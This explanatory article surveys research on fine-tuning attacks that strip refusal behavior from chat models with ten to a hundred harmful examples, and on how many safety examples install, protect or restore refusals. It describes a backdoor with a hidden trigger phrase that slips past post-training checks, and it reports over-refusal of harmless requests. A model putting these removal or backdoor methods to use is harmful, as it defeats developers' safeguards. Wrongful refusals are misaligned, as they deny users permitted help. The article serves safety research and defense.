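# Removing and Restoring Safety Behavior by Fine-Tuning: How Many Examples Each Takes

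## Refusal training and how few examples undo it

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies that build chat assistants on such models train them to turn down requests for help with serious harm, such as writing malware or running a fraud. A reply that declines a harmful request is a *refusal*, and a model already trained to refuse harmful requests while helping with ordinary ones is an *aligned model*. ("Alignment" has a wider sense in AI safety, roughly that a system does what its makers or users intend. Research on refusals mostly uses the narrow one.)

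Refusing is learned behavior, and further training can remove it. Since 2023, researchers have found in a series of models that training on ten to a hundred examples of harmful requests with compliant answers removes most refusals, although developers had used far more data to make those models safe. The reason for this difference is unclear. Compliance may simply be easier to teach than refusal. Or developers may train refusals in a way that leaves them fragile, in which case different training might help. The two amounts of data may also not be comparable, because they were used for different tasks.

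### How models learn to refuse

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. The resulting model writes fluently but has no settled habit of helping or refusing. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that predicting text is a different aim from following instructions helpfully and harmlessly, so a pretrained model does not necessarily behave as its developer wants.

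Developers close that gap with *fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model on a much smaller dataset. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a person or another model writes the reply the developer wants for each of many requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate those replies. Most of the requests are ordinary, but some are harmful, and for those the desired reply is a refusal.

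Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies to the same request, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and training shifts the assistant toward replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the compared replies, without a scoring model. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO as the typical ways of getting a model to detect harmful prompts and refuse them. A finished assistant's refusals thus come from several rounds of training that mix safety data with other data, so it is hard to say how many examples the refusals alone required.

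### What counts as one example

An example for supervised fine-tuning has up to three parts: a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), a user's message and the target reply. In a *harmful example*, the user asks for something harmful and the target reply supplies it. In a *safety example*, the request is equally harmful but the target reply is safe, usually a refusal. A *benign example* contains no harmful content and no refusal. A harmful example and a safety example can contain exactly the same request and differ only in the reply, so they are comparable units, at least in form.

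Fine-tuning on *m* examples amounts to solving this problem, at least approximately:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here θ is the aligned model's weights and Δθ is the change that training makes to them. In the *i*-th training example, *s* is the system prompt, *u* is the user's message, *a* is the target reply, and *p* is the probability that the changed model assigns to that reply. Training lowers the sum by making the target replies more probable. The formula has no term for anything the model learned earlier, so old behavior survives only to the extent that the change in the weights happens to leave it intact.

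Training approaches the minimum in *gradient steps*. Each step computes how the weights should change to make the replies in a batch of examples more probable, then moves the weights slightly in that direction. One pass through the whole dataset is an *epoch*. The number of steps depends on the number of examples, the batch size and the number of epochs, so ten examples repeated for ten epochs can update the weights about as many times as a hundred examples used once. Researchers also differ in which weights they train. *Full-parameter fine-tuning* updates all of them, while *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them, which takes far fewer computing resources.

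Ten to a hundred examples is a normal dataset for ordinary customization. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers adapting its models, sets a minimum of 10 examples, mentions improvements from 50 to 100 and recommends starting with 50. Those figures are for tasks like sorting texts into categories or writing in a fixed format. The number of harmful examples that removes refusals is very small compared with the data used in safety training, but it is close to the number OpenAI suggests for teaching a finished assistant a new habit.

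### How researchers measure the loss

Researchers test whether a fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests by sending it a fixed list of them and scoring the replies. The *attack success rate* is the share of those requests the model answers instead of refusing.

Qi and colleagues used a stricter measure, the *harmfulness rate*. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 then scored the reply to each instruction from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, using the usage policy and a scoring guide. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that score 5, so a harmful answer that is only partly helpful does not count. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses a similar five-point scale but counts every reply that scores 3 or more. That rule would give the same set of replies an equal or higher rate, so percentages from the two papers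 are not interchangeable.

Other researchers look for the refusal itself, often by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot". But fine-tuning changes a model's style, so the model may decline in words that the search misses. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports only rates from an AI judge because phrase matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that varies from model to model.

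In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored 91,090 replies to harmful requests in two ways. One method searched the opening of each reply for refusal phrases and checked that the text was coherent. The other used Llama Guard, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 replies, a little over a tenth. In 92% of the disagreements, the reply contained no stock refusal but Llama Guard rated it safe. Lee and colleagues examined 535 such replies from one group of experiments and found an explicit legal or ethical warning in 360. The typical reply restated the request and then remarked that it was illegal or unkind.

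Two such measures can give quite different refusal rates for the same model. Lee and colleagues left Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 out of their study because it refused only 16 to 18% of harmful requests before they modified it. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model with a classifier as judge and a partly different list of requests. They recorded an initial attack success rate of 23.6%, which, taken at face value, means the model refused more than three quarters of the requests. Disagreements on this scale matter when a study compares, say, 20% with 30%, but they cannot explain the fall from nearly complete refusal to nearly none seen in the experiments with harmful examples.

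### The experiment of October 2023

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues at Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford published the experiment that started the comparison. They chose one closed model and one with published weights. The closed model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran on OpenAI's servers and which customers could fine-tune only by uploading data. The other was Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which had been trained on safety data with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

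The researchers drew 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples from a collection of adversarial conversations that Anthropic had assembled. They checked by hand that every example was harmful and made sure none overlapped with the 330 test instructions. They then fine-tuned each model for five epochs and tested it before and after with the same system prompt, so that the prompt could not account for the difference in results.

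| Harmfulness rate | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The first ten examples did nearly all the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and another ninety added three percentage points to its harmfulness rate. Qi and colleagues didn't try fewer than ten, so a smaller number might have been enough. Ten examples did somewhat less damage to Llama-2, and a hundred did no more than fifty. Fine-tuning on ten examples through OpenAI's service cost less than 20 cents.

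The Llama-2 runs used a batch size of ten, so training on ten examples for five epochs took five gradient steps. Those five steps raised the share of instructions that got a fully harmful answer from one in 330 to half. By the same arithmetic, the hundred-example run took fifty steps.

The test instructions covered 11 kinds of harm, and ten short conversations cannot have taught the model the facts it needed to answer them. The model must have learned those facts in pretraining and retained them through safety training. The harmful examples changed whether it used that knowledge. Qi and colleagues similarly concluded that RLHF and safety fine-tuning make "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

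They describe the asymmetry in two ways. Their introduction compares the "thousands or millions of data points" used for safety tuning with the at most 100 harmful examples used to undo it. Later, after noting the five gradient steps, they write of an "unsettling asymmetry" between what attackers can do and how well current alignment methods hold up. This second point is about security, and it holds whatever the ratio of examples turns out to be, because a safeguard is weak if anyone with fine-tuning access can remove it for very little money.

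The comparison of how much data each takes is less reliable as a measurement. The larger number is a rough range that spans a factor of a thousand, and it describes how much data developers used, whereas the smaller number describes how much was enough for the attack. Nobody in that experiment tested how few safety examples would have produced the same refusals. A developer might use a million data points where a few thousand would do. Safety training must also do more than an attack, because the model has to recognize many kinds of harmful request in many wordings and still answer harmless questions that resemble them.

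Two further experiments in the same paper suggest that the number of examples isn't the only thing that matters. In one, Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that contained no harmful content but trained the model to act as a completely obedient assistant. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Llama-2's rate peaked at 72.1% after five epochs. With a hundred openly harmful examples, by contrast, the number of epochs made little difference.

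In the other experiment, fine-tuning for one epoch on Alpaca, a widely used dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and that of Llama-2 from 0.3% to 16.1%. A user could therefore make a model more harmful without meaning to. The increase was smaller than with harmful examples and took a much larger dataset.

### The same test on newer models

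Experiments published in 2026 suggest that the weakness found in 2023 has persisted, at least in the open models that researchers can easily obtain, even though developers have changed their safety training a good deal since Llama-2.

The most systematic counts come from Lee and colleagues (October 2026). They fine-tuned six aligned models with LoRA on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples, three times for each combination. They drew new examples each time, which shows how much the result depends on chance. The table gives the range of refusal rates over three runs before fine-tuning and after 100 examples. It also gives, from a related set of runs, the smallest number of examples at which all three attempts left the model refusing at most a fifth of harmful requests.

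| Model | Refusals before | After 100 examples | Examples needed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92–96% | 0% | 5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 91–93% | 0% | 5 |
| OLMo-2-13B-Instruct | 99–100% | 0–2% | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 97–99% | 0–1% | 25 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 99–100% | 0–2% | 25 |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 99–100% | 1–6% | 25 |

With 100 examples, the six models differ little. Llama Guard rated between 84 and 98% of the replies unsafe, which agrees with the phrase search. The differences appear with fewer examples. Of the 90 runs, 18 left more than a fifth of refusals in place, and all 18 used 5 or 10 examples. Near the threshold, the result depends heavily on which examples are drawn. Ten examples were enough to undo OLMo-2-13B's refusal training in all three runs behind the table, but in a separate comparison neither five nor ten was enough.

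Tulu-3-8B-DPO and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 model but went through different fine-tuning and preference training. Removing refusals took 5 examples for one model and 25 for the other. This single comparison is weak evidence that the number of examples needed depends partly on how the developer trained the refusals.

How much refusal a few examples remove also depends on the experimental setup. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on ten synthetic harmful examples and measured attack success rates of 69 to 75% on three lists of harmful requests. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 67.5 to 74%. Both losses were severe, but the Llama model still refused a quarter or more of the requests, whereas five examples had cut its refusal rate to between 0 and 5% in Lee and colleagues' direct comparison. The two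 studies used different examples, training settings and scoring. A statement like "ten examples are enough" therefore describes an entire setup rather than a fixed property of a model.

With a hundred examples, the results again agree across setups. In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues used a hundred harmful examples to raise the attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 23.6% to 98.5% on Mistral 7B and from 12.1% to 98.8% on Qwen2.5 7B. The rate on the Llama model stayed about as high when they mixed the harmful examples into ordinary data, reaching 96.7% with a dataset of database queries and 93.6% with one of school mathematics problems. Without the harmful examples, those datasets produced rates of 18.5% and 7.6%.

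All the models in these counts date from 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters (weights), which is small by the standards of late 2026. Experiments with harmless data have included somewhat newer models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025, on database queries, and its attack success rate rose from 0 to 12.4%. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), which includes two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, reports that the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of 138 runs on harmless data. These results give no reason to think that newer models are immune, but the experiments did not test how many harmful examples it would take to undo refusal training in one of today's leading models.

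### What a defender might be counting

Against the attacker's one task, removal, a defender has three, and each comes with its own count of safety examples.

*Installation* means teaching refusals to a model that never had them. Qi and colleagues cite Federico Bianchi and others, who fine-tuned the first Llama model, which had no safety training, on Alpaca with safety examples mixed in. *Protection* means keeping an aligned model's refusals while somebody fine-tunes it for another purpose. Qi and colleagues tried this by adding 100 of Bianchi's safety examples to the 100 harmful examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. *Restoration* means bringing back refusals that a model has lost, for instance by fine-tuning it again. Zhang and colleagues attempt this with a single safety example.

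The famous contrast between a hundred examples and thousands or millions sets removing refusals against installing them, or more accurately against a developer's entire safety training. Removal starts from a finished assistant that can already follow requests, answer in full sentences and draw on harmful material learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning only has to shift the choice between two replies that the model can already produce. Installation may start from a model that has never learned to decline a request, and it has to teach the model which requests to refuse.

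Restoration starts from a different point than the original safety training did. After Qi and colleagues' smallest attack, Llama-2 was five gradient steps away from the aligned model that Meta had released. Those steps disturbed what safety training had put into the weights, but there is no reason to assume that they erased it. Restoring it might take ten examples or thousands, and we can't infer which from the amount of data the original training needed. Someone who wants to know whether safe behavior is inherently harder to learn than harmful behavior should compare removal with restoration, since they run in opposite directions between roughly the same two points. If both take about ten examples, then the much larger number needed for the original training is weak evidence about safety in particular, and mostly reflects the difference between building a behavior and switching it on or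 off.

Protection is better measured by the proportion of safety examples than by their number, because their effect depends on how much other data is in the same training run. A hundred safety examples may do a lot to offset a hundred harmful ones but have little effect among fifty thousand.

The standards of success also differ. Researchers call an attack successful when the model answers most harmful requests, and Qi and colleagues made headlines when ten examples got Llama-2 to answer 50% of them. A developer would not release a model that refused only half of all harmful requests. The developer also has to avoid *wrongful refusals*, in which the model turns down a harmless request, perhaps because it contains a word like "kill". A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so any count of safety examples also needs a test with harmless requests.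 *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, for example, pairs its 420 harmful prompts with 350 harmless ones.

### Who controls the training data

Who runs the fine-tuning determines whether a defender can use safety examples. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines a closed model as one that is available only through its developer's interface and that the developer can change, restrict or withdraw. If the developer offers fine-tuning, the customer uploads a dataset, the developer trains the model on its own servers, and the customer can use the result but never receives the weights. The developer can therefore intervene before, during and after training.

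A fine-tuning provider can screen the data before training, but in 2023 this worked badly. When Qi and colleagues ran the hundred harmful instructions through OpenAI's moderation tool, it flagged 17 of them, and the fine-tuning service's own screening blocked none. A better filter was possible, since GPT-4 as a judge gave all hundred the highest harmfulness score, but it too failed to flag the ten examples about the obedient assistant.

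During training, the company can mix safety examples into the customer's data, as Qi and colleagues proposed. Similarly, customers who fine-tune Amazon's Nova models through AWS, its cloud business, can choose to blend their own examples with data that Amazon used to train Nova, including a category named "responsible AI". AWS's *Nova Data Mixing* covers how large a share to give one's own data (80 to 90% for a narrow task, 50 to 70% as a general default) and which of Amazon's categories suit the task. This helps customers who want to keep the model's safety training. An attacker would presumably leave the "responsible AI" category out, so a provider who wanted protection against attackers would have to make the mixture compulsory.

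The company can test a model after fine-tuning it. OpenAI tests for 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many replies in any category fail. These tests catch fine-tuning that simply removes refusals, but a determined customer can design training data to get past them. Qi and colleagues trained a model on 100 safety examples and 100 harmful ones that all contained a hidden trigger phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on ordinary test instructions and 63.3% when the phrase was included.

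OpenAI, where the research began, is scaling back hosted fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start after May 7, 2026, and existing customers can't create new jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown on October 23, 2026, so the better-known half of the 2023 experiment, which used that model, can't be repeated after that date.

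Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model, run it and train it further. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on such models, stresses that a developer cannot recall them after release and that users can get around the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. Because this fine-tuning doesn't have to go through the developer, nobody can screen the training data or require users to include safety examples. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) compared eight leading AI companies and found that Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of their most advanced models. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba had published the weights of less advanced ones. None of the published models had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

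Qi and colleagues suggest that the developer of an open model could write conditions into its license, such as requiring anyone who fine-tunes it to mix in safety data or pass certain tests before releasing the result. They concede that monitoring and enforcement would be difficult. Such a rule would influence a well-meaning company that fine-tunes a public model on its customer service records and wants to keep the model's refusals. That company could also use the counts of how many safety examples it takes to protect or restore them. The developer's only defense against someone who wants to remove the refusals is the training done before the weights were released.

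## Teaching refusals to a model that lacks them

Researchers test how many safety examples a model needs to learn to refuse by teaching a pretrained model to follow ordinary instructions and varying the number of safety examples. In these experiments, a few hundred are enough to make a model refuse most harmful requests, but it is harder to keep the model answering harmless ones.

### Where the 3% figure comes from

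Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They used three pretrained models with no safety training: Meta's first LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Falcon with 7 billion. They fine-tuned each on 20,000 Alpaca examples, either alone or together with 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples.

To build their safety examples, Bianchi and colleagues drew 2,000 questions at random from Anthropic's collection of adversarial conversations, which also supplied the harmful examples for Qi and colleagues' attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the questions as instructions and wrote safe replies, most of them refusals, and the researchers reviewed the replies by hand.

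The smaller LLaMA, trained on Alpaca alone, gave unsafe replies to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples made its replies less harmful on average, and Bianchi and colleagues concluded that 500 to 1,000 were enough to make them substantially less harmful. The larger LLaMA and Falcon showed the same pattern. None of the amounts of safety data tested caused a clear loss on general benchmarks.

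The main safety measure was a small classifier, trained on human ratings, that scores replies from 0 (harmless) to 4 (strongly toxic). With 500 safety examples, LLaMA averaged 1.22 on the malicious instructions. MPT-7B-Chat, a public chat model whose training data included conversations about harmful requests, scored 1.65. OpenAI's moderation tool and a blind comparison of replies by two of the researchers showed the same downward trend. The "substantial reduction" is in a mean harm score rather than a refusal rate, so it can't be compared directly with the attack success rates for removal.

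*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (ICLR 2024) describes the amount in its abstract as "just 3% safety examples". Three percent of the 20,000 ordinary examples would be 600, but the nearest amounts tested were 500 and 1,000, which are 2.4% and 4.8% of the combined data. Because the number of ordinary examples never changed, the experiment can't show whether the number of safety examples matters or their share.

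The training also differed from an attack in its number of steps and the makeup of its batches. Bianchi and colleagues used batches of 128 and up to four passes through the data. With 500 safety examples, a four-pass run takes roughly 600 gradient steps, and an average batch contains about three safety examples. Qi and colleagues' smallest attack on Llama-2 took five steps, and every batch consisted entirely of harmful examples. So comparing 500 safety examples with 10 harmful ones also means comparing examples mixed into other data with examples used alone.

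The models behind the 3% figure had no alignment to preserve, so the figure doesn't measure how many safety examples an aligned model needs during later fine-tuning. That number could be lower or higher. Other researchers still often cite the figure as evidence about protecting existing alignment. Pham and colleagues, whose own experiment comes next, cite it for the claim that "adding a small number of safety examples during fine-tuning can preserve alignment".

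### How safety rises with the number of examples

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured the effect in smaller increments. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety data. They scored replies to 700 harmful prompts with Bianchi and colleagues' classifier, and measured the attack success rate on prompts from SALAD-Bench, a large safety test, that had been reworded to get past refusals.

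The harm scores and the first set of attack success rates below are averages over ten random draws of safety examples. For the last column, Pham and colleagues kept only examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal, and selected evenly across categories of harm.

| Safety examples added | Relative to Alpaca data | Harm score (0–4) | Attack success, random examples | Attack success, selected refusals |
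|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.37 | about 58% | – |
| 50 | 0.25% | 2.16 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.75% | 1.48 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.25% | 0.95 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 350 | 1.75% | 0.75 | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| 500 | 2.5% | 0.64 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.57 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Adding 50 randomly chosen safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones does little to lower the attack success rate. The next 200 lower it by 36 percentage points, and the 750 after that by only seven more. Most of the improvement this dataset can produce comes from about the first 250 to 350 examples.

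Pham and colleagues present the experiment as protecting safety behavior that a model already has. But their Llama 2 model was most likely the pretrained version. They cite it as "Llama 2 7b", without the "Chat" in the aligned version's name, and elsewhere they distinguish Llama 3 from Llama 3 Instruct. The scores also fit this reading. With 100 random safety examples, Llama 2 had a harm score of 1.84, close to pretrained Llama 3's 1.80, while Llama 3 Instruct had 0.83. The table is therefore better evidence about installing safety behavior than about protecting it, and the Instruct result suggests that protecting it takes fewer examples.

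Pham and colleagues reduced their model's harmfulness score by 41%, from 2.37 to 1.39, by adding 100 refusals to 20,000 training examples. They chose these refusals for their similarity to known categories of harm; 100 drawn at random reduced the score by 22%. The abstract claims a reduction of up to 41% with "only 0.05% additional training data", but 100 examples is 0.5% of 20,000. An addition of 0.05% would be ten examples, and the smallest set they tried had fifty. The error is presumably a misplaced decimal point, but it understates the number of refusals used by a factor of ten.

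### Harmless requests that the model refuses

Bianchi and colleagues also gave their models 50 prompts from an early version of XSTest, a list of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo or how to kill weeds. The more safety examples they had used in training, the more of these prompts the model refused. With 2,000 safety examples, more than half of the replies showed what Bianchi and colleagues call "exaggerated safety". They suspect this happened because the training data contained too few examples resembling the XSTest prompts.

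Pham and colleagues likewise found that as they added safety examples, the gains in safety shrank and wrongful refusals became more common. A developer who keeps adding refusals after the first few hundred gets less safety from each one and makes the model less useful.

A model that receives safety data in pretraining can still refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes two such refusals by SafeLM, which was trained this way. The model declined to design a diaper advertisement because it would not help with anything about children's products, and it refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style because that was "not appropriate".

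### One target for removal, two for installation

Wrongful refusals suggest an explanation for the difference in numbers. An attacker wants the model to answer harmful requests and doesn't mind if it answers everything. A developer wants it to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. Let *r*(*x*) be the probability that a model refuses request *x*, *H* the harmful requests and *B* the harmless ones. The attacker wants to make the first of these quantities small, and the developer the second:

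$$E_{\text{removal}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in H}[r(x)] \qquad\qquad E_{\text{installation}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in H}[1-r(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in B}[r(x)]$$

The weight λ expresses how much the developer cares about wrongful refusals. If the model never refuses, the attacker's error is zero, but the developer's error is 1. If it always refuses, the developer's error is λ. To bring the developer's error below both values, the model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even when they look alike.

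This account clearly describes the two tasks correctly, but it may not explain how many safety examples are needed. Learning to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones might take many more examples of refusals, or a modest number might be enough if the training data also contains harmless requests with helpful answers. Experiments that measure both how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones can help decide between these possibilities.

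### Does the second target take more safety examples?

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, held the number of refusals fixed and varied the rest of the data for a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 291,223 instruction examples, the model refused only about 1 to 3% of harmful requests. In an early attempt at safety training, they greatly increased the number of refusals without adding general data, and the model then refused half of the harmless test requests.

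The controlled experiment consisted of six training runs. Each used the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful replies to benign requests, but the share of general data in the mixture rose from 10% to 60% across the runs. The rate of wrongful refusals fell from 32.4% at the lowest share to 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. The model refused every harmful test request at shares up to 30%, and between 87.5% and 93.8% of them at higher shares.

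Those tests had only 34 harmless and 16 harmful requests, so 5.9% means the model wrongly refused two harmless requests, and 87.5% means it failed to refuse two harmful ones. The rise at 60% could easily be chance. The fall from eleven wrongful refusals to two is less likely to be, and the final model did well on larger tests. Trained on a mixture with about 48% general data, it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

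*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The model studied most closely, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, initially refused some harmful requests but answered 60% of the plainly worded ones. The paper's attack success rates are averages over three tests, one with plain requests and two with requests that an automated method rewrote to get past refusals.

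They tried 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples. Using 1,000 instead of 100 greatly reduced the attack success rate and slightly increased wrongful refusals. When they left out the 100 benign examples they normally included, the attack success rate dropped to 1.3–2.0%, but the model wrongly refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests. With the benign examples, the attack success rate was 4.0–7.3% and the model wrongly refused at most 12%.

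Zhang, Loye and colleagues' hundred benign examples probably limited wrongful refusals because they came from XSTest itself, so each was a harmless request that sounded dangerous. Bianchi and colleagues' models wrongly refused more than half of the XSTest prompts despite 20,000 examples from Alpaca, where most requests are plainly harmless. The two teams used different models and safety data, so this is not a controlled comparison. Zhang, Loye and colleagues' result also somewhat overstates how well the method works, because they tested for wrongful refusals on the other 150 XSTest prompts.

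Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, built a dataset on this principle, with 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 harmless requests that sound harmful. A language model rewrote each harmless request until it set off a safety classifier while a second model still rated it harmless. The researchers chose the safety examples using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. They repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new safety-related features per word, so that a small set would cover many kinds of harm.

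The researchers fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3.1 8B first on Alpaca, which gave it no safety training, and then on various safety datasets. The table shows average scores on six tests with harmful requests and five with harmless ones. TRIDENT-Edge is an older dataset that contains only safety examples. WildJailbreak, also older, contains both harmful and harmless requests.

| Training data | Unsafe replies | Wrongful refusals |
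|---|---|---|
| 2,400 safety examples | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 harmless look-alikes | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| 2,400 harmless look-alikes | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

Replacing half of the safety examples with harmless look-alikes halved the rate of wrongful refusals and raised the rate of unsafe replies by about two percentage points. Using eight times as many examples from TRIDENT-Edge changed each rate by less than three points. This suggests that more refusal examples do little to teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

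The WildJailbreak rows complicate this, because Llama made fewer errors of both kinds when trained on about a hundred times as much data. Many WildJailbreak prompts are *jailbreaks*, harmful requests worded to get past refusals, and a model may need many examples of them. But when Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the full WildJailbreak set left unsafe replies at about 10% and reduced wrongful refusals only from 33% to 28%. Either way, WildJailbreak did worse overall than the 2,400 examples that Li and colleagues chose.

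This evidence suggests that the two-sided target mainly requires adding benign examples to the safety examples, especially benign ones that resemble harmful requests. Some researchers now set the proportion in advance. The safety datasets in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), for example, contain two benign requests for every harmful one. The benign examples slightly reduced safety in all three experiments. Extra safety examples might reverse that, but none of the three teams measured how many it would take. Li and colleagues also did not report trying smaller versions of their final mixture, so although 1,200 examples of each kind worked, fewer might have too.

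The need for harmless examples can explain only a small part of the imbalance. Including one harmless example for each harmful one doubles the size of the dataset, and including two triples it, but a million examples is 100,000 times as many as ten.

### What the safety examples contain

Wrongful refusals also depend on how the safe replies read. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples. They rewrote the safe replies in several versions. One contained only a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), one only the reasons why the request is harmful, and one both. They then repeated the training with larger safety sets. These are the wrongful refusals of Llama 3.1 8B on harmless XSTest prompts:

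| Content of the safe replies | 256 safety examples | 2,048 safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 52% | 84% |
| Stock refusal and reasons | 61% | 65% |
| Reasons only | 29% | 30% |

On two lists of plainly worded harmful requests, the Llama models in all six cells answered between 0 and 6%. Eight times as many safety examples thus brought almost no extra safety on these tests, because 256 had already achieved nearly all there was to gain. With stock refusals, the additional examples made the model much less useful. With reasons alone, wrongful refusals stayed level for Llama, although they rose from 35% to 46% for Qwen2.5 7B. (The absolute rates are high partly because Kim and Kim counted an answer with any disclaimer as a refusal.)

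Kim and Kim think that a stock opening teaches the model to react to superficial cues, such as the word "kill". To test this, they attached the stock refusal only to training examples that contained one chosen word. The Llama model then answered fewer harmless requests containing that word. For "shoot", the share it answered fell from 88% to 72%. Starting every explanation with "Thank you for asking!" also increased wrongful refusals, so a fixed opening causes some of them even when it isn't a refusal itself.

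The best version named the specific action and explained what was wrong with it. After training on 256 such examples, Llama 3.1 8B answered 4% and 5% of the requests on the two harmful lists, and 80% and 72% on two harmless ones. Meta's own aligned version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered 7% and 4% of the harmful requests and 85% and 82% of the harmless ones. On these tests, a few hundred carefully written examples come close to a developer's full safety training, both in refusing harmful requests and in answering harmless ones. The training mixture contained no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

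These lists don't cover everything that safety training is for. On four safety tests that included jailbreaks, the Llama model trained on reasons alone answered between 8% and 29% of harmful requests. Bianchi and colleagues also found that models trained on questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide") than models trained on instructions did. Part of a developer's larger dataset presumably covers such variations, but these experiments didn't measure how much.

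The content of the replies can matter even more for reasoning models. Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on several sets of 1,000 safety examples, each with the same 100 benign requests. Training on a fixed refusal with no reasoning before it left the average attack success rate unchanged at 63.3%. Safe replies written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, lowered it to 38.0%. Many of those replies rejected the harmful request but hesitated over harmless parts of its framing, such as a role the model was supposed to play. When the researchers prompted DeepSeek-R1 to refuse without such hesitation, training on the new replies lowered the rate to 6.7%.

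The training method also matters. Menezes and colleagues tried three times to teach refusals with DPO before succeeding with supervised fine-tuning. In one attempt, the model learned to prefer the refusal in almost every training pair but still refused none of 16 new harmful requests. Another attempt used about 28,400 pairs and also failed to stop the model from complying. Someone who knew only the total amount of safety data in this project would think that teaching refusals takes a very large number of examples. The developers' "thousands or millions" could include a lot of data that had equally little effect.

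### How few examples could be enough

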